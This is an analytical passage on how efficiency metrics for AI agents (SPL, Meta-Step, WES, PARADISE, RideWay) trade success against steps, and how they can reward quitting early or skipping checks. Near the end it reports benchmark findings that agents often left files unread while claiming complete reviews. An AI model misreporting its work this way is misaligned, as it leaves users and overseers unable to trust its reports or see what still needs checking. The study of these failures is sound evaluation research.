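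Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, each with a reference length of 10 steps and a limit of 50 steps. Agent A succeeds on eight tasks in 20 steps each and reaches the limit on the other two. Agent B succeeds on four tasks in 10 steps each and gives up on the other six after 5 steps. Agent A completes twice as many tasks, but agent B takes half as many steps when it succeeds.

### Success weighted by path length

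The best-known combined score comes from robot navigation. Anderson and colleagues, who also proposed the DONE action, wanted a single number for comparing agents that find their way through buildings. They defined success weighted by path length, or SPL, as

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(L_i,\ \ell_i)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route to the goal and $L_i$ is the distance the agent traveled. A failed run has $s_i=0$ and so scores 0. A successful run scores 1 if the agent took the shortest route and 0.5 if it traveled twice as far. The maximum in the denominator stops any run from scoring more than 1.

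SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful runs, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent scores 0.5 if it succeeds half the time by the shortest route, or if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. They expected 0.5 to be a good score in a complex building the agent had never seen. They recommended SPL as the primary measure of navigation, and Wang and colleagues still call it a key metric in their 2026 survey.

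The formula also works with steps in place of meters. Agent A then scores $0.8 \times 10/20 = 0.40$ and agent B scores $0.4 \times 10/10 = 0.40$, so they tie.

The two scores are tied, but agent A's is more precise. On 100 tasks with the same pattern of results, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4 points for agent A and ±10 points for agent B. Agent B's average varies more because its runs score either 0 or 1, while agent A's score either 0 or 0.5. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), a set of recommendations for testing robots that search for objects, lists high variance among the known problems with SPL and attributes it to the all-or-nothing definition of success.

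*ObjectNav Revisited* also warns against comparing SPL between sets of tasks with very different route lengths. A 2-meter detour lowers a perfect score to 0.5 on a 2-meter route, but only to 0.91 on a 20-meter route. The same problem occurs with steps. An agent that always takes two extra steps to check its work would score 0.5 on two-step tasks and 0.91 on twenty-step tasks.

Another objection to SPL is that the shortest route may not be the fastest. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) tested simulated robots that moved at up to 0.25 meters per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second. Suppose the shortest route for such a robot is 5 meters long with one right-angle corner. If the robot stops at the corner to turn, it needs 29 seconds, 20 to travel and 9 to turn. If it can steer while moving, it could instead follow a 5.5-meter curve and finish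 in 22 seconds. The slower run gets a perfect SPL of 1, while the faster run gets 0.91.

SPL also has no penalty for pausing or turning on the spot, since neither adds distance. *ObjectNav Revisited* sees an advantage in this, because distance does not depend on how a robot's actions are defined and so allows comparisons between different robots. Yokoyama and colleagues proposed measuring time instead:

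$$\text{SCT} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i\,\frac{T_i}{\max(C_i,\ T_i)},$$

where $C_i$ is the time the robot took and $T_i$ is the shortest time in which a robot with its abilities could have reached the goal. If 22 seconds is the fastest possible time in the example, the curved run scores 1 and the run with the stop scores 0.76. On a real robot, their steering agent was 35% faster than one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

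Counting steps would penalize turning on the spot but would not capture differences in speed. A step-based SPL would give the desktop agents Agent S2 and GTA1 almost equal scores on the remote-login task, although GTA1 took nearly twice as long. A time-based score would reflect the difference, but it needs a reference time, which nobody can calculate for desktop work.

### Leaving out the failures, then dividing by the success rate

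The ratio that Xue and colleagues used for web agents divides the agent's steps by a person's, counting only the tasks the agent solved. Agent A gets 2.0 and agent B gets 1.0, so agent B looks twice as good. But an agent that solved one task in 10 steps and failed the other nine would also get 1.0, so the ratio only makes sense alongside a success rate.

Combining success and steps into one score would have changed the ranking in their 2025 tests, where Operator solved 61.3% of the tasks at 2.6 times the human length and Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 56.3% at about human length. If every solved task had the average ratio, SPL in steps would be 0.56 for Claude, about 0.3 for the other four agents and 0.24 for Operator, which would rank last despite solving the most tasks. The real gap would be smaller, because variation around these averages raises Operator's score and lowers the others',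 but readers who saw only the combined score could easily miss that Operator solved twice as many tasks as most of its rivals.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Plan*, a paper on memory for language-model agents, propose a score they call Meta-Step. It divides the mean number of steps in successful runs by the success rate:

$$\text{Meta-Step} = \frac{\bar t_{\text{succ}}}{p}.$$

Meta-Step divides an agent's average step count by its success rate, so lower scores are better. The division is meant to account for agents that have a low average step count because they succeed only on easy tasks. Agents A and B tie again, at $20/0.8 = 25$ and $10/0.4 = 25$. When every task has the same reference length and all of an agent's successes take the same number of steps, Meta-Step equals the reference length divided by SPL, so the two metrics rank agents in the same order.

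It is tempting to read Meta-Step as the number of steps an agent spends for each task it completes. That number is the total steps in all runs divided by the number of successes:

$$\frac{\bar t_{\text{all}}}{p} = \bar t_{\text{succ}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar t_{\text{fail}}.$$

The two are equal only if failed and successful runs have the same average length. Agent A takes 260 steps for eight successes, or 32.5 per success, and agent B takes 70 steps for four, or 17.5 per success.

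The difference also affects the paper's own results. Liu and colleagues tested four memory systems with the model Qwen3-32B on planning puzzles. The last column below follows from their success rates and average step counts:

| System | Success rate | Steps per successful run | Meta-Step | All steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Plan | 52.8% | 15.4 | 29.2 | 42 |
| Hiplan | 22.2% | 13.5 | 60.7 | 119 |
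| ReasoningBank | 23.9% | 15.8 | 65.9 | 111 |
| G-Memory | 25.6% | 18.2 | 71.7 | 105 |

M-Plan ranks first both by Meta-Step and when the steps in failed runs count in full, but the order of the other three systems changes. Hiplan is the best of those three by Meta-Step and the worst by the full count. The averages imply that all four systems spent about 30 steps on each failed puzzle, roughly twice as many as on a solved one, so Meta-Step understates the steps used in failed runs.

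Counting tokens narrows or reverses M-Plan's lead over ReasoningBank. On the same puzzles, M-Plan used about 170,000 tokens per task and ReasoningBank about 70,000. Dividing by the success rates gives roughly 320,000 tokens per solved puzzle for M-Plan and 290,000 for ReasoningBank. M-Plan saves steps partly by making extra model calls to write plans and hints, and a step count doesn't include those calls.

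Meta-Step also does not fully correct for easy tasks. Suppose one agent solves only short tasks and another solves the same tasks plus some long ones. Dividing by the success rate improves the second agent's score for solving more tasks, but the length of the extra tasks still counts against it. SPL avoids this by comparing each run with the reference length of its own task.

### Penalizing long failures

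SPL and Meta-Step both ignore how long failed runs last. Abhyankar and colleagues, who recorded human solutions to the OSWorld desktop tasks, wanted a score that also penalized agents for wasting steps on failures. Their Weighted Efficiency Score, or WES, is

$$\text{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} s_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{t_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar t_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is now the human step count, $t_i$ is the agent's step count, $\bar t_{\text{fail}}$ is the mean number of steps in failed runs and $S$ is the step limit. The first factor closely resembles SPL. The second is 1 if the agent fails immediately and 0 if every failed run reaches the limit. It breaks the tie between the two agents:

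| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Steps relative to reference, successes only | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SPL, in steps | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Meta-Step | 25 | 25 |
| WES | 0 | 0.36 |

Agent A's two failed runs each lasted 50 steps, so its second factor is $1-50/50=0$. Agent B's failed runs lasted 5 steps, so its second factor is 0.9. Agent A completed eight of ten tasks, but its WES is 0, the same as that of an agent that completed none.

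The penalty depends on the average length of the failures, not their number. An agent that succeeds on nine of the ten tasks in 10 steps each and reaches the limit on the tenth therefore scores zero. If it had also failed a second task after 5 steps, its failures would average 27.5 steps and its WES would rise to $0.8 \times 0.45 = 0.36$. WES is undefined for an agent with no failures, because there are no failure lengths to average.

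This defect can affect real results. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, M-Plan succeeded on 99.3% of tasks with Qwen3-32B. Liu and colleagues indicate that failed runs in this game have a fixed length, which is about 50 steps judging by their averages. If that is the step limit, M-Plan's WES is zero.

Abhyankar and colleagues describe the second factor as close to 1 when an agent completes most tasks or fails very quickly. The formula does only the latter. To do both, it could divide the total steps in failed runs by the steps allowed over all runs:

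$$1-\frac{\sum_i (1-s_i)\,t_i}{R\,S}.$$

The agent with nine successes would then score 0.81 instead of zero. Agent A would score 0.32 and agent B 0.38, so agent B would still rank first, but by a much smaller margin.

WES has two further problems. Each agent's penalty uses its own step limit, which Abhyankar and colleagues consider the fairest policy because agents with higher limits may take more steps. But if an agent always gives up after 20 steps, raising its limit from 50 to 100 increases the second factor from 0.6 to 0.8 even though the agent behaves the same. The first factor also isn't capped at 1, as SPL is, so a run shorter than the human solution counts as more than one success. If a person needs 40 steps and an agent writes a script that does the job in 2, that run counts as much as 20 successful runs of 40 steps each.

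The published scores for older agents show how far WES can depart from the success rate:

| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | WES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 | 50 | 34.5% | 6.6% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots and text descriptions | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% |

GPT-4o solved less than a third as many tasks as InfantAgent but got a slightly higher WES. These figures do not show whether GPT-4o took more direct routes, gave up sooner or beat the human step count on a few tasks, because WES multiplies all of these together.

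For the same reason, the claim that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary is hard to interpret. These figures come from dividing the best agent's success rate by its WES. If that agent's failures averaged 25 of the 50 allowed steps, the penalty alone would account for a factor of two, and the extra steps for factors of only about 1.3 and 2.2. Under the same assumption, an agent that matched the human step count on every success would still seem to take twice as many steps as necessary.

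### Asking users how much success is worth

Whether agent A or agent B is better depends on the value of a completed task. Suppose completing a task is worth as much as saving $v$ steps. Agent A completes 0.8 tasks and takes 26 steps per attempt, so its net value is $0.8v-26$. Agent B's net value is $0.4v-7$. Agent A is better if $v$ is more than 47.5. At ten cents a step, agent A is better for any task worth more than $4.75 to its user. SPL, Meta-Step and WES each contain an exchange rate between success and steps, but it comes from the form of the equation rather than from anything known about users.

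Researchers on spoken dialogue systems faced this problem in the 1990s. Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone agents that gave train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail, while the other moved on and relied on callers to correct it. The agent that asked for confirmation succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and there was no way to tell which difference mattered more.

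In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting user satisfaction decide. Their score is

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa) - \sum_j w_j\,\mathcal N(c_j).$$

Here $\kappa$ measures task success, and each $c_j$ is a cost such as the number of utterances. $\mathcal N$ expresses a value as its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so that quantities in different units can be added. Evaluators find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_j$ by asking users how satisfied they were and using linear regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to their satisfaction.

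The success measure $\kappa$ allows for partial success and lucky guesses. If the agent and the caller exchange the correct details a share $P_A$ of the time, and chance alone would produce a share $P_E$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_A-P_E}{1-P_E}.$$

A value of 0 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every detail was right.

Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method on invented data from 16 callers, eight per agent:

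| Average per call | Agent that asks for confirmation | Agent that relies on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, $\kappa$ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings | 27 | 10.1 |
| User satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2 | 3.5 |

The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances dropped out of the model because it rose and fell almost exactly with repairs. The agent that relied on corrections scored 0.44 and the other scored −0.44, though the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. Since the data are invented, the example shows how the method works but not what real callers prefer.

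A PARADISE score subtracts costs from success, whereas SPL multiplies success by efficiency. In PARADISE, having few repairs can therefore outweigh failing the task. With the weights from the example, a call that got most details wrong ($\kappa=0.19$) but contained no repairs would score about 0.5, while a fully successful call with 30 repair utterances would score about −0.4. The score also depends on which agents are compared, because adding a third agent changes the means and standard deviations.

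Walker and colleagues cautioned against applying weights from one task or agent to another. They also noted that $\kappa$ is no higher when an agent finds a better solution, such as an express train instead of a slow one. A later review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), describes the framework as a widely used baseline but says it is "now used much less" because newer chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

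### Fitting the penalties to human preferences

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It gives a failed run zero and doesn't penalize steps up to the reference length, as in SPL, and it bases its weights on people's judgments, as in PARADISE. The researchers, who work for the ride-hailing company Didi, tested 24 models on 58 Chinese-language tasks for an agent that books rides. The agent has 26 tools for jobs such as finding addresses, estimating travel times and making bookings, and a language model plays the customer. Each model attempted every task three times, and a panel of three other language models decided whether each run succeeded. A person who checked 75 of the verdicts agreed with 90.7% of them.

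The benchmark counts tool calls and messages to the customer separately, because a customer notices an extra question but not an extra database search. Human staff did each task with the same simulated customer, and their median counts serve as the reference. Let $e_{\text{tool}}$ and $e_{\text{turn}}$ be the numbers of calls and messages beyond the reference, or zero if there were none. A successful run then scores

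$$U = 0.8838^{\,e_{\text{tool}}}\times 0.7829^{\,e_{\text{turn}}},$$

and a failed run scores 0. Each excess call lowers the score by about 12% and each excess message by about 22%. A successful run with two excess calls and three excess messages scores 0.37. About 90% of the 496 successful runs that the researchers used for comparisons had at least one excess call or message, so the discount applies to most successes.

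The discount depends on the number of excess steps, not their proportion. Five extra tool calls reduce the score to 0.54 whether the task needs five calls or twenty, while SPL would give 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If the steps of agents A and B were tool calls, agent A's ten excess calls would reduce each of its successes to 0.29. Agent A would then score 0.23 overall, compared with 0.40 for agent B.

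To set the two penalties, Han and colleagues showed annotators pairs of successful runs on the same task and asked which was more efficient. The annotators read the full conversations but did not see the models' names or the step counts. The researchers gave each run a cost,

$$C = a\,e_{\text{tool}} + b\,e_{\text{turn}},$$

and assumed that the chance of an annotator preferring run $i$ to run $j$ is

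$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_j-C_i)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to infer a scale from paired comparisons. Two equally penalized runs are equally likely to be preferred, and the chance shifts toward the less penalized run as the gap grows. The best fit to 320 judgments on 44 of the tasks was $a=0.1235$ and $b=0.2448$, so an excess message counts about twice as much as an excess tool call, with a 90% interval for the ratio of 1.4 to 3.0. The penalty factors in the score are $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$.

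The researchers then tested the score on the other 14 tasks. Annotators expressed a preference in 75 pairs, and the score predicted 59 of them, or 78.7%:

| Pairs | Number | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Excess messages differ by more than three | 41 | 100% |
| Excess messages differ by one to three | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only tool calls differ | 22 | 50% |
| All pairs | 75 | 78.7% |

The score matched the annotators' preferences in 90.6% of the pairs where the number of excess messages differed, but this came mostly from pairs with large differences. When only the number of tool calls differed, the score did no better than chance, because annotators preferred the run with fewer calls and the run with more calls 11 times each.

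A second annotator judged 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them, so the choices were not random. The annotators seem to have considered what the calls were for. In one pair, a customer who had asked for a male driver and a no-smoking car changed the time of the trip. One agent finished in 5 calls but lost these preferences, while the other took 10 calls and reapplied the preferences to both bookings. In another pair, the preferred run used 28 calls instead of 20 to plan a sightseeing tour, and 18 of the 28 checked travel times between stops. In all 11 pairs where the score wrongly favored the run with fewer calls, Han and colleagues found that the extra calls were mainly for checking.

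Other excess calls were clearly wasteful. An agent that had to book a ride to a McDonald's made 18 more calls than the reference, including five searches based on wrong guesses, before it used the destination the customer had given. A call count doesn't distinguish those searches from the travel-time checks.

The fitted weights added little on this test. Adding excess calls and messages with equal weight predicted the preference in 58 of the 75 pairs (77.3%), one fewer than the fitted score. A rule that compared messages first and used calls only to break ties predicted 60 (80%). With so few pairs, none of these differences means much.

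The model with the highest success rate, MiMo v2.5 Pro, ranked only tenth on the combined score. Han and colleagues present this as the clearest evidence that frequent success does not guarantee efficiency. But the success rate covers all 58 tasks, while the ranking covers only the 14 test tasks. The last column below divides each model's combined score by its success rate on those 14 tasks, which gives the average score of its successful runs:

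| Model | Rank | Success, 58 tasks | Success, 14 tasks | Combined score | Score per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 75.3% | 88.1% | 0.705 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 2 | 74.1% | 92.9% | 0.661 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 81.6% | 88.1% | 0.606 | 0.69 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 10 | 87.4% | 78.6% | 0.590 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 82.2% | 76.2% | 0.443 | 0.58 |

MiMo's successful runs were more efficient than those of second-ranked Qwen 3.7 Max, but MiMo ranked lower because it failed more of the 14 tasks. With the same efficiency and an 87.4% success rate, it would have scored about 0.66 and ranked third. The ranks are imprecise because the 90% intervals of all neighboring models overlap.

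Comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 better shows why efficiency is worth measuring. They succeeded equally often on the 14 tasks, but GPT-5.5's successful runs scored 0.80 on average and Claude's scored 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the least efficient successful runs of the five models, mainly because it made extra tool calls. However, the score predicted human preferences no better than chance for this kind of excess.

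The preference data also cannot show how much efficiency should count against success, because annotators compared only successful runs. Doubling both $a$ and $b$ would not change the predicted winner of any pair, so the 78.7% would stay the same. But the score of a successful run with two excess messages would fall from 0.61 to 0.38, and a model that often succeeds with extra messages could rank below one that succeeds less often without them. To set the size of the penalties as well as their ratio, the researchers would also have to ask people to choose between a slow success and a higher risk of failure.

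## Do these measures reward runs that stop early or skip work?

An agent can lower its step count by finding a shorter route, but also by giving up, succeeding only on easy tasks, or skipping checks. The formula determines which of these improve its score, and some formulas reward them strongly.

### Quick failures and partial work

The mean number of steps over all runs falls whenever the failed runs get shorter. In the earlier comparison, agent B averages 7 steps per run and agent A averages 26, largely because agent B's failed runs stop after 5 steps.

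On some benchmarks, failed runs tend to be short. In WebShop, a simulated online store, agents mostly fail by buying the wrong product early. Liu and colleagues therefore did not compare agents by their average steps over all runs when they tested the M-Plan memory system on WebShop.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports both quick and slow failures in tests on 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip using several websites. On four of the seven tasks where GPT-5.4 scored zero, it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps. In six of its 12 zero-score runs, Claude Opus 4.6 kept collecting information until it ran out of steps, without producing what the user asked for. Both kinds of failure score zero, but only the second raises the mean step count.

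Each task has about six requirements, and a run fully succeeds only if it meets them all. Jang and colleagues also report a score per step. If $r_i$ is the share of requirements met on task $i$, $t_i$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the number of tasks, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{r_i}{t_i}.$$

They chose this ratio because they did not know the shortest solution to each task, which SPL requires.

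| Model | Tasks fully completed | Requirements met | Steps per task | Score per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 49.8% | 80.4 | 0.79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 38.4% | 41.7 | 1.12% |

GPT-5.4-mini fully completed less than a quarter as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 but got a higher score per step. This measure favors partial work because further work raises the score only if it earns credit faster per step than the work so far. Suppose a task has six requirements, and an agent needs 5 steps to meet the first and 60 to meet them all. The agent scores (1/6)/5, or 3.3%, if it stops after the first requirement, but only 1/60, or 1.7%, if it finishes the task.

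Score per step can also stay almost the same when an agent achieves much more. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.6 from 100 to 200 steps, the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 44.5% to 76.5%, while its score per step went from 1.06% to 1.08%. They take the steady ratio to mean that the agent was still doing useful work after step 100, which seems right. But a reader who saw only the ratio would miss the 32-point improvement in full completion.

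None of the models could have been optimized for this score, since Jang and colleagues introduced it with the benchmark. The results show what the formula rewards, but they don't show why GPT-5.4 sometimes stopped early.

### Successes on easy tasks

Leaving failed runs out of the average favors agents that succeed mostly on easy tasks, and Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira give enough detail to measure the effect. They divide the ScienceWorld tasks by the length of the reference solution into short (up to 20 steps), medium (21 to 50) and long (more than 50). Adding only the memory module to their agent gave these results:

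| Tasks | Success, original agent | Steps per success | Success, with memory | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 33.0% | 11.8 | 46.6% | 10.8 |
| Medium | 11.9% | 20.8 | 11.9% | 44.1 |
| Long | 25.9% | 37.4 | 20.7% | 40.0 |
| All | 24.0% | 24.5 | 26.9% | 24.0 |

The overall average fell slightly, although the agent with memory took more steps on medium and long tasks. It also succeeded on fewer of the long ones. Judging by the percentages, short tasks grew from about 43% of all successes to 56%. If the mix of successes had stayed the same, the agent with memory would have averaged about 28 steps instead of 24.

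Much of that difference comes from the medium tasks, where each agent had only about eight successes, so a few very long runs could explain the jump to 44.1. But the pattern also holds without the medium tasks. The average for short and long tasks fell from 24.8 steps to 21.6, but would have risen to 25.6 with the original mix.

The same calculation helps explain the larger improvement from the full system, which also included self-correction and lowered the average from 24.5 steps to 19.3. With the original mix of successes, the full system would have averaged about 21.7 steps. It was therefore more efficient, but nearly half of the apparent gain came from solving more short tasks.

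### What a step limit cuts off

Under a step limit, a run that would have succeeded with more steps counts as a failure. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of steps on 39% of the Odysseys tasks. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200, it had fully completed 59.5% of the tasks by step 150, 67.0% by step 180, and 76.5% by step 200, and the completion rate was still rising at that point.

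Extra steps did not help every model. On 76 of the hardest tasks, Qwen-3.5-9B had completed one (about 1%) by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose from about 10% to 64.5% between those steps. The measured gap between the two models would therefore be about 9 points with a 100-step limit and 63 points with a 200-step limit.

Time and cost are practical reasons to use the lower limit. A 100-step run with Claude Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50, and a user who would leave after 30 minutes gains nothing from a success that takes an hour. But many users could leave a task running overnight, and a 100-step score is weak evidence of how well the agent would serve them.

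A step limit can lower some agents' scores even when it is well above the length of the reference solutions. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply conflicting information. The reference solutions average 10.3 steps, and the standard limit is 20. Raising the limit to 40 increased Claude Opus 5's score by 1.8 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 10.0, which narrowed the gap between them by about 8 points.

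Differences of this size can change a ranking. In *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents use software to arrange and animate 3D scenes, and each scene gets a graded score out of 100. When the limit rose from 10 to 150 steps, the overall scores of the 11 model configurations rose by between 12.0 and 27.7 points, and their order changed. The scores for lower limits came from grading saved versions of the scenes, not from running the agents again. An agent that knew it had only ten steps might have worked differently.

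Allowing more steps doesn't always change how agents rank. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) compares an agent without past experience to the same agent using each of two methods for learning from experience. With no steps allowed beyond the shortest path, the success rates were 0%, 7% and 15%. All three rose as the allowance grew to six extra steps, but their order stayed the same. This test used a single underlying model, so it is weaker evidence about comparisons between models.

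Tight step limits can also lower the success rate of agents that work carefully. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested written guidance that tells a programming agent to reproduce a bug and trace its cause before writing a fix. The agent solved 23.4% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps, 30.8% with 100 and 33.0% with 200. At 50 steps, it often ran out of steps while preparing and never reached the fix, so it did worse than if it had started on the fix immediately. With 100 steps or more, preparing first improved its results. Only the 200-step result is an average of several trials, so the exact limit at which preparation starts to help is uncertain.

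Raising the limit eventually stops helping. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks with many rounds of tool use, success rose when the limit went from 5 tool calls to 10, but hardly changed at 15. A robot-planning agent in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) succeeded on 51.5% of tasks with 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The paper attributes the final drop to errors that build up over longer runs, but a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. Only testing at several limits, as these studies did, shows whether a score depends on the cutoff.

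### When SPL penalizes checking

SPL does not reward giving up, because a failed run scores zero however short it is. But it can give an agent a lower score if the agent takes extra steps to check its work.

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in runs of $L$ steps, and the reference length is $\ell$, which is no greater than $L$. A check adds $c$ steps to each run and raises the chance of success to $p'$. SPL changes from

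$$p\,\frac{\ell}{L} \quad\text{to}\quad p'\,\frac{\ell}{L+c},$$

so the score improves only if

$$\frac{p'}{p} > \frac{L+c}{L}.$$

An extra check raises SPL only if it increases success by a larger percentage than it increases length. An agent that matches a reference length of 10 steps and succeeds 80% of the time has an SPL of 0.80. Adding a two-step check that raises its success rate to 90% halves its failures but lowers its SPL to $0.9 \times 10/12 = 0.75$, because success grows by 12.5% and length by 20%.

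The better the agent already is, the more a check has to achieve. For a two-step check on a ten-step run, the requirements are:

| Success rate without the check | Success rate needed to break even | Share of failures the check must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 84% | 47% |
| 80% | 96% | 80% |
| 90% | 108% | Impossible |

Even a check that prevents every failure lowers the agent's score if the agent already succeeds more than $L/(L+c)$ of the time, which is 83% here. The threshold is lower for short tasks. In the four-step address change, looking up the order again afterward would add one step and lower the SPL of any agent that already succeeds more than 80% of the time.

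The check adds two steps and raises success by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the user if completing the task is worth more than 20 steps. A shop that has to resend a parcel would probably value completion much more highly than that. People also seem to appreciate some extra work, since annotators for the ride-booking benchmark RideWay preferred the run with more tool calls as often as the run with fewer.

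The penalty also depends on the reference length. If the reference solution had included the two-step check, it would be 12 steps long, and the agent would score 0.80 without the check and 0.90 with it. Benchmark designers could remove the penalty by counting sensible checks as part of the task. They would have to decide which checks are sensible, but they already make similar choices when they record the shortest solution.

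This result is about the SPL formula and does not show that any current agent skips checks for this reason. It would matter in practice if developers chose or trained agents by SPL.

### When a quick failure is useful

Failing quickly is useful if a person can take over. Agent B's user learns after 5 steps that the agent cannot do the task, while agent A's user finds out after 50. But agent B leaves six of the ten tasks to the person, and agent A leaves only two.

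Retrying can also turn quick failures into an advantage. Agent A takes 32.5 steps per success and agent B takes 17.5. If agent B's failures are due to chance, so that every new attempt has a 40% chance of success, it can try again until it succeeds. On average, it fails 1.5 times at 5 steps each before a 10-step success, which makes 17.5 steps in total. If it always fails on the same six tasks, new attempts only add steps:

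| | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, one attempt | 80% | 26 | 32.5 |
| Agent B, one attempt | 40% | 7 | 17.5 |
| Agent B, up to four attempts, failures due to chance | 87% | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| Agent B, up to four attempts, same tasks always fail | 40% | 16 | 40 |

With up to four attempts, agent B does better than agent A on every measure in the table if B's failures are due to chance, but worse on success and steps per success if they are systematic. A single run per task gives 17.5 steps per success in both cases, so evaluators need repeated runs to find out which kind of failure B has.

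An experiment in *SCOPE* (2025) suggests how stubborn failures can be. SCOPE is a method for improving an agent's instructions using its own earlier runs. To test whether the original agent had simply run out of time, the researchers gave it 50% more steps:

| Agent | Score on GAIA | Score on DeepSearch | Times it hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7% | 14.0% | 255 |
| Original, 50% more steps | 33.1% | 14.0% | 250 |
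| With SCOPE | 57.0% | 32.0% | 139 |

On GAIA and DeepSearch, two sets of questions that require research and tool use, raising the agent's step limit made almost no difference, and the agent hit the higher limit nearly as often as the lower one. Better instructions helped far more. The researchers conclude that the agent repeated the same errors however many steps it had. A fresh attempt, unlike a longer run, might avoid the error by chance.

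### Reviews that leave files unread

A person can take over only if the agent discloses that it has not finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) examines how often agents do so. In its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent must review a set of files and write a one-page report. The five scenarios are a security audit, a cloud infrastructure check, a software release decision, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team. The sets range from 100 to 519 files, each small enough for the proprietary models to hold in memory at once.

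The researchers ran each of 12 models 20 times on each of the five scenarios, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them. A program counted a file as opened if the record of the run contained at least one line that appeared in that file and no other. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. The researchers also planted one to four serious defects in each set, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, and checked which ones the report mentioned.

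| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

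Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. But agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, so the false claim does not explain the missed defects. Finding defects depended on how much the agent had read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had appeared in their tool results and 1.8% when it had not. The scenarios also differ in difficulty, and many of the honest reports came from the proof review, where defects were especially hard to find. Users can at least see from an honest report where to look next.

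In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to delegate part of the reading to other agents or prohibited them from delegating. Delegation raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 31%.

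The test sets a low bar for counting a file as opened, so it probably understates how much the agents skipped. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. But the researchers made the scenarios demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The rates may therefore be much lower for ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real programming sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. That figure measures something different from the test's rates, since most real sessions don't involve reading hundreds of files and the 2% covers only severe cases.

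Neither study shows why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, because a grader who sees only the final report may prefer a confident report to one that mentions gaps. They did not test this explanation, since their experiment varied the models, the files and the use of delegation, but not how developers had trained or scored the agents.

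### Training agents to take fewer steps

The incentive becomes direct when developers use a score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. A simple reward subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for every step:

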